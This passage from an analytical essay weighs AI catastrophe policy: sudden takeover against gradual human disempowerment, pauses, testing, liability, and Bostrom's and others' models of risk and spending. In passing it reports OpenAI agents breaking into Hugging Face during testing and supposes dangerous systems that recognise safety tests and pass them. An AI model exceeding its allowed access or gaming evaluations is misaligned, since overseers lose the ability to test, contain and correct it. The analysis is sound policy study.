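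People could lose influence without any agent breaking a rule, but the evidence on this is much weaker. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI says it uses AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, and Google reports using AI in almost all work that involves writing code. These companies make AI and have strong reasons to use it early, so their figures are weak evidence about its use in hospitals, courts or governments.

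Other available measures show much less change. In the American Medical Association's surveys, 12% of doctors reported using AI to help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023, and labour's share of US income has long stayed at around 60%. But the survey figures are old, and labour's share is a poor measure of people's influence. It could fall because of trade or monopolies, and it could hold steady while highly paid managers approved whatever AI recommended.

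People can delegate work without losing control of it. A director who delegates 90% of decisions can remain in charge if she understands the results and can take the work back. In its September report, a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. A measure of human influence should therefore test whether people can still do these things, which the share of work they delegate doesn't show.

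Suppose officials review 1,000 AI decisions a year and overturn 50 of them. The next year they review 10,000 and again overturn 50, so the rate falls from 5% to 0.5%. The AI may have improved, or the officials may have stopped reading carefully. To find out, someone could insert 100 deliberate errors each year and count how many the officials catch. If that number fell from 80 to 20, human oversight would have weakened even if the AI had become more accurate.

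An organisation could also have its staff do a delegated task without AI for a week every year and see how well they managed. If people could still catch errors and do the work as AI took on more of it, the gradual disempowerment thesis would look weaker. If both abilities declined but retraining restored them, the harm would be recoverable. If they kept declining despite serious attempts at retraining, that would be the clearest early evidence that people were permanently losing control.

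## How the expected pattern of harm changes policy

Suppose one world faces a single 18.3% chance of losing its entire long-term future, while a second loses 2% of its future's remaining value every year for ten years. The expected value kept is about 81.7% in both (0.98^10 ≈ 0.817). Monitoring that starts after the catastrophe saves nothing in the first world, but people in the second can still save most of their future after the losses begin. If they stop the losses after year three, they lose only about 5.9%.

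The second world loses this advantage if nobody notices the early losses, or if people notice but can't stop them.

| What happens in the second world | Value lost after ten years |
|---|---|
| People stop the loss after year three | 5.9% |
| They notice after year three but can only halve the yearly loss | 12.3% |
| They notice only after year eight, then stop it | 14.9% |
| They notice at once but can never stop it | 18.3% |

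In the last case, there is no reason for the loss to end after ten years. At 2% a year, about half the value is gone after 34 years.

Only prevention helps the first world, where halving the chance of catastrophe would save about 9 percentage points. Monitoring would save as much in the second world only if people stopped the loss within a little under five years.

The danger of a sudden loss can also last for years. If each of ten years carries a 2% chance of total loss, the combined chance is again 18.3%, and removing the danger after year three would again cut it to 5.9%. But three safe years provide little evidence about whether the danger is real. Someone who began 50% sure that it was real would still be about 48% sure, because a world with that risk has a 94% chance of getting through three years. People can measure a gradual loss every year, but they get evidence about a sudden one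 only if there are near misses, which is why the break-ins of 2026 matter so much to people who fear a sudden loss.

### What each policy assumes

Kasirzadeh recommends different institutions for decisive and accumulative risks. For decisive risks, she wants central control similar to nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system. She thinks governments can combine the two approaches.

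The table applies the same kind of reasoning to seven common proposals.

| Policy | Harm it suits best | Harm it does little about |
|---|---|---|
| A global ban or pause before AI reaches some threshold | Sudden total loss | Gradual loss caused by AI already in use |
| Testing and licensing | Harm from one system whose faults show up in tests | Hidden goals, or many systems that are each safe |
| Incident reporting and liability | Repeated harm that people survive | A first failure that is fatal |
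| Resilience | Partial, recoverable harm | An AI that keeps attacking the survivors |
| Protecting people's economic and political influence | Gradual loss of control | A takeover within days |
| Preventing people from seizing power with AI | Lock-in under a few rulers | AI with goals of its own |
| Delaying lock-in | Permanent but partial loss | Extinction |

Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban on training stronger systems, which makes most sense if there is a point after which a failure can't be corrected. Governments wouldn't need to know exactly where that point is, as long as they stopped well short of it. But under the ban, companies and armies could still replace people with the systems they already have, so the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could continue, though probably more slowly.

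Testing works only if dangerous systems behave differently from safe ones during tests. In one model from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes that a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its true risk of causing a catastrophe. Suppose a regulator thinks a new system is equally likely to carry an 80% risk or a 5% risk. If it passes one such test, the chance that it is the dangerous kind falls from 50% to 17%. After a second pass, it falls to 4%. But if dangerous systems recognise the tests and always pass, a pass is no evidence of safety.

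Licensing can also miss harm that no single system causes. If a regulator correctly finds each of 100 systems harmless, and each in turn takes over 0.5% of the decisions people still make, people end up making 39% fewer decisions.

Liability is meant to make companies pay for harm, so that they take care to avoid it. It can't do this when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that US government agencies value an average American life at $10 million or more. At $10 million each, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80,000 trillion, and a 1% chance of them would cost $800 trillion. The owners of a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion, so the same 1% chance costs them at most $10 billion. And if everyone died, nobody would be left to sue. Liability therefore suits the frauds,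 accidents and cyberattacks that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Incident reporting is useful for sudden disasters too, because it can reveal the near misses that come before them.

Resilience includes food stocks, spare equipment and power systems that people can run by hand. People who care mainly about those alive today will value it because it makes many moderate disasters less deadly. It matters most for the long-term future in a rare disaster that would otherwise have killed the last survivors.

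To protect their influence, people might keep human officers in charge of the police and army, tax AI profits before governments come to depend on them, or make officials practise their work without AI. They have to do this while the state still needs its citizens to function.

Respondents to the Summit on Existential Security's survey widely supported measures against people who would use AI to seize power. These measures are useful against both a coup that takes a day and a government that slowly removes every check on itself. People who don't fear any particular ruler might also want to delay lock-in, for example by making treaties expire unless governments renew them. Delay is most valuable if many possible futures fall between nearly worthless and nearly the best. If Dichotomy were true, the main reason to delay would be to avoid locking in a future with almost no value.

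Some measures help against nearly every pattern. One is to keep AI from controlling weapons and critical infrastructure without human approval, which the joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three people behind *AI 2027* supports. This makes a sudden takeover harder. It also leaves people in government who could refuse an order, and engineers who can repair a failed power grid.

### When one protection weakens another

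Central control is the clearest case of a policy that reduces one danger and increases another. Suppose an international authority takes charge of all advanced AI, which cuts the chance of a takeover by a rogue system from 10% to 4%. If there is no takeover, there is a 5% chance that the people running the authority make their own rule permanent, leaving only a fifth of the future's value. If a takeover leaves nothing and a future without either disaster is worth 1, then

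without the authority: 0.90

with the authority: 0.96 × (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92

The authority is worth having. But if the chance of a takeover was only 5%, and the authority cuts it to 2%, the totals are 0.95 without the authority and about 0.94 with it. As with the strong world government in an earlier example, whether to accept the danger the authority creates depends on how likely a takeover is without it.

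Someone who cares only about people now living might want the authority in both cases. If a takeover would kill everyone, the authority would prevent 480 million expected deaths in the first case and 240 million in the second, while a permanent tyranny might kill far fewer people.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it exempts national security, work may move from companies to the military, where there is less public oversight and a greater risk of an AI-assisted coup. Enforcing it may require a powerful surveillance system that outlasts its purpose. Work may also move to secret projects or less careful countries. Governments may extend a short pause until it becomes permanent. If a pause comes too early and people decide it was pointless, they may be less willing to pause when it would help.

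A pause can turn gradual progress into a sudden jump, because computers may keep improving while AI training stops. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner put the historical growth of computing power at 20–30% a year. At 30%, available computing power would grow to 3.7 times its initial level during a five-year pause. Developers could then immediately train much stronger systems, and institutions would have had no practice with the intermediate ones. A pause that also limited chip production would avoid this problem but would need even more enforcement.

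The risk of concentrated power also depends on who does the pausing. The leading developer could use its lead over competitors for extra safety work. This needs no new authority and ends when somebody catches up, but Bostrom estimates that current leads last only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer but would carry more risk of militarisation and bureaucracy. An international prohibition that covered everyone could avoid a military exemption, but nobody would be free to continue if the ban became permanent by mistake. A permanent ban is a small danger to someone who is nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, but it could be one of the policy's worst outcomes for someone who expects recoverable harm.

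Policies against concentrated power can also conflict with policies against rogue AI. If many companies and countries have advanced AI, no single group can easily dominate the others. But then any careless developer could release a dangerous system, and a pause would have to include every developer.

### How long people now alive should wait

Bostrom works out when launching superintelligence would be best for people who already exist, leaving aside future generations and unusual considerations such as trade with aliens. He writes that "developing superintelligence is not like playing Russian roulette" and compares it instead to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing and disease.

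In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, and life expectancy becomes about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. When the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and p is the chance of disaster, launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

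This holds for any p below about 97%. If superintelligence would extend average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit falls to 33%.

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. In the model, each year of waiting costs about 2.5% of those still alive, who die of ordinary causes, so waiting is worthwhile only while the danger falls fast enough to make up for this. Bostrom's formula for the best delay implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

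(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which safety research reduces the danger. The table shows the results for two starting risks.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
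| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The yearly reductions are relative, so a 10% reduction lowers a risk of 50% to 45%. The longest waits come when research progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths, and if it is very fast, people don't need to wait long.

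People of different ages would disagree about when to launch. If the risk fell by 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live would want to launch at a risk of 48%, while someone with 60 years left would wait until it fell to 13%. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off tends to favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain. Some changes to the model favour waiting longer. For example, if people value extra years less when they already expect to live for centuries, they will take fewer chances with the years they have.

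In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can study the real system instead of guessing about it. Most of the easy gains come within weeks to about a year. The best plan is therefore often to reach that point quickly, then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

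A late pause is safe only if developers can contain the system while they study it. In the model, nothing goes wrong before launch. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the real test has already begun by then, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. If the system could escape, the best time to pause would be earlier, even if researchers learned less from the pause.

The model also fits sudden death much better than gradual loss. Suppose a launch goes well at first, but people slowly lose control and the survivors all die 200 years later. Someone alive at the launch could expect to live about 186 years. By Bostrom's go-or-never-go test, launching would then be worthwhile unless the risk of immediate death was above about 79%. But if humanity could otherwise have lasted a million years, extinction after 200 years would lose nearly as much of the future as extinction now.

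A takeover that spared people would count as a loss only if it made their lives shorter or worse. Bostrom suggests that the tolerable chance of *misaligned* superintelligence could be as high as 100%, because it is far from certain that such a system would kill everyone. But survivors might not get 1,400 good years. Greenblatt counts people whom an AI keeps in shelters as survivors, and an AI that spends a billionth of its resources on people might not cure ageing.

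### How much to spend on safety

Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI, and calculates how much people should spend to make it less dangerous. He starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States lost nearly 4% of its economic output when people limited their activities in response. If people value a life at $10 million, they should each pay $100,000, more than a year's output per person, to avoid a 1% chance of death.

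People shouldn't pay that much if the money does little to reduce the risk. Jones's main case is a one-time 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending a whole year's output would eliminate a quarter of the risk, and no amount of spending could eliminate more than half. He places no value on future generations. Under these assumptions, people should spend 15.8% of output every year for the ten years, or about $13,000 per American per year. This would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

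| Change to the main case | Best yearly spending, share of output |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can eliminate only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output eliminates only a fifth of the part that spending can eliminate | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years instead of ten | 10.2% |
| Future people also count, with a modest weight | 29.5% |

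In the last row, the number of future people who count equals the number of people alive today, and each future life is worth twice the remaining life of an average American. This gives future people a tiny weight compared with the total view, on which there could be trillions of them, but it nearly doubles the best level of spending.

Nobody knows how effective safety spending is, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, still ignoring future generations. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. In 33.1% of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending could do little to reduce it. The other two thirds averaged about 12%. This is a strong argument for finding out which safety work reduces risk, since the same budget could be far too small or a complete waste.

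Because Jones assumes a single event at a known date, all the useful spending comes before it. If harm were gradual, people could spend a little on monitoring at first and more on whichever problems appeared, which would save the money they might have spent on dangers that never arrived. But if the early harm weakened the institutions that had to respond, waiting would make each later dollar less effective.

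### How much risk to accept for faster growth

Growiec and Prettner compare a world without an AI takeover, where people's consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with a world run by AI, where it may grow by 30% a year but humanity may die out. They imagine a planner who makes the best decision for everyone and values benefits 3% less for each year of delay. The risk of extinction this planner would accept depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer.

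| Kind of extinction risk | Wealth loses value quickly | Wealth loses value more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Accept if below about 0.001% | Accept if below about 45% |
| Certain, but delayed | Accept if at least 379 years away | Accept if at least 42 years away |
| Rising gradually as people get richer | Never accept | Accept if it rises slowly enough |

C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum at which life has any value. In the first column, wellbeing is 1 − 1/C, which never exceeds 1 however rich people become. In the second, it is ln(C), which has no limit. Growiec and Prettner consider the first formula more realistic, and conclude that a planner would usually refuse to build such AI unless it was almost completely safe.

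That conclusion depends heavily on how well off people are at the start. The published results imply that C begins at about 47,000. People then already have 99.998% of the greatest possible wellbeing, so growth can add at most 0.002%. If they began at ten times the minimum instead, the same calculation would allow an immediate extinction risk of about 5.5%. The 0.001% figure is therefore weak evidence that people should refuse almost any risk, although 5.5% is still lower than many experts' estimates of the risk.

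The less cautious planner would still accept a high risk when that risk rises over time. At 30% growth, the risk could start at about 0.9% a year and increase from there, so humanity would last about 52 years on average. The planner accepts this because consumption would grow so fast during those years, and because later benefits count for little at a 3% yearly discount. Someone who gave the distant future equal weight would reject the trade.

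The less cautious planner would still give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year for ever, to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction. At 30% growth, consumption increases eightfold in about seven years, so giving up seven eighths of it for ever is equivalent to getting rich seven years later. People today couldn't live on an eighth of what they consume, so the figure is better evidence for accepting a delay than for spending most of today's income on research.

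Bostrom's 97% and the cautious planner's 0.001% differ so much because they rest on different assumptions about what people stand to gain and lose, not on different forecasts about AI. Bostrom considers people who would soon die anyway and whom superintelligence could save. Growiec and Prettner's planner acts for a humanity that would otherwise continue indefinitely and would gain only faster growth. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that the gamble would look better if AI also reduced other causes of death. They leave out AI accidents and deliberate misuse, which would make it look worse.

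### Delay and the weight of the future

The usual longtermist case for delaying AI is that a catastrophe could destroy nearly all future value, while a delay would lose only a few years of it. Barnett thinks this argument holds for an asteroid that would kill everything, but not for an AI takeover, because the AIs could build their own civilisation. If their lives were as valuable as human lives, an impartial utilitarian would have little reason to prefer a human future. He concludes that the usual argument depends on a special attachment to the human species.

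He accepts that there could be good utilitarian arguments for delay, since AIs might not be conscious, might create enormous suffering, or might care less about wellbeing than people do. But he complains that advocates of delay seldom support these claims with evidence. He adds that people who care about the living should also worry about what would be lost by waiting.

His example is a ten-year pause that reduces the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. About 68 million people die each year, so 680 million, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die during the pause. If AI could have saved them all, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths and prevent only about 82 million expected deaths. It would have to prevent more than eight times as many to be worthwhile for people now living.

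One critic accepted the arithmetic but disputed the inputs, because he expected a pause to reduce the risk by considerably more than one percentage point a year. If the reduction were one point a year, a ten-year pause would prevent deaths equal to 10% of the population, slightly more than the 8.3% it would cause. The critic, who was in his mid-twenties, also pointed out that he was unlikely to die of natural causes within 20 years. Barnett replied that an average American man of 25 has about a 4.3% chance of dying before he is 45, and asked about the critic's older relatives.

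Others disputed the comparison between human and AI civilisations. One critic objected that equal value is a strong claim, and that Barnett can't simply leave his opponents to disprove it. Barnett answered that an AI civilisation might be better or worse than a human one. Another critic expected later generations to share more of today's values than AIs would, and added that people have obligations to those who came before them and those who will come after.

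A small extension of Barnett's example shows how much turns on this. Let the value of all people now living be 1, and let W be the value of the long future under human control. If AIs that replaced humanity would achieve a share s of W, the net effect of the pause is

0.01 × (1 + W × (1 − s)) − 0.083

The table gives the result as a percentage of the value of everyone now living.

| Value of the long future (W) | AI successors achieve nothing | They achieve 90% as much | They achieve as much as humans |
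|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.3% | −7.3% | −7.3% |
| 10 | +2.7% | −6.3% | −7.3% |
| 100 | +93% | +2.7% | −7.3% |
| 1,000 | +993% | +93% | −7.3% |

If only people now living count, Barnett is right about his example whatever the AIs are like. If AI successors would achieve nothing, the pause becomes worthwhile once the long-term future matters a little over seven times as much as everyone alive today. On the total view it could matter millions of times more, and the pause would then be worthwhile even if AIs were expected to achieve 99.9% as much as humans. Barnett's conclusion holds on that view only if the expected value of an AI future is almost exactly as high as that of a human one, or higher. His argument that the uncertainty goes both ways would have to show this, not merely that an AI civilisation could be very good.

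How much a pause harms people now living also depends on what is paused. The critic in his mid-twenties thought better policies would achieve much of what a pause does while allowing substantially better medical research. If medical AI saved half of the 680 million people who would otherwise die during the pause, and AI successors would achieve nothing, the pause would be worthwhile for anyone who valued the long future at a little over three times the lives of people now living.
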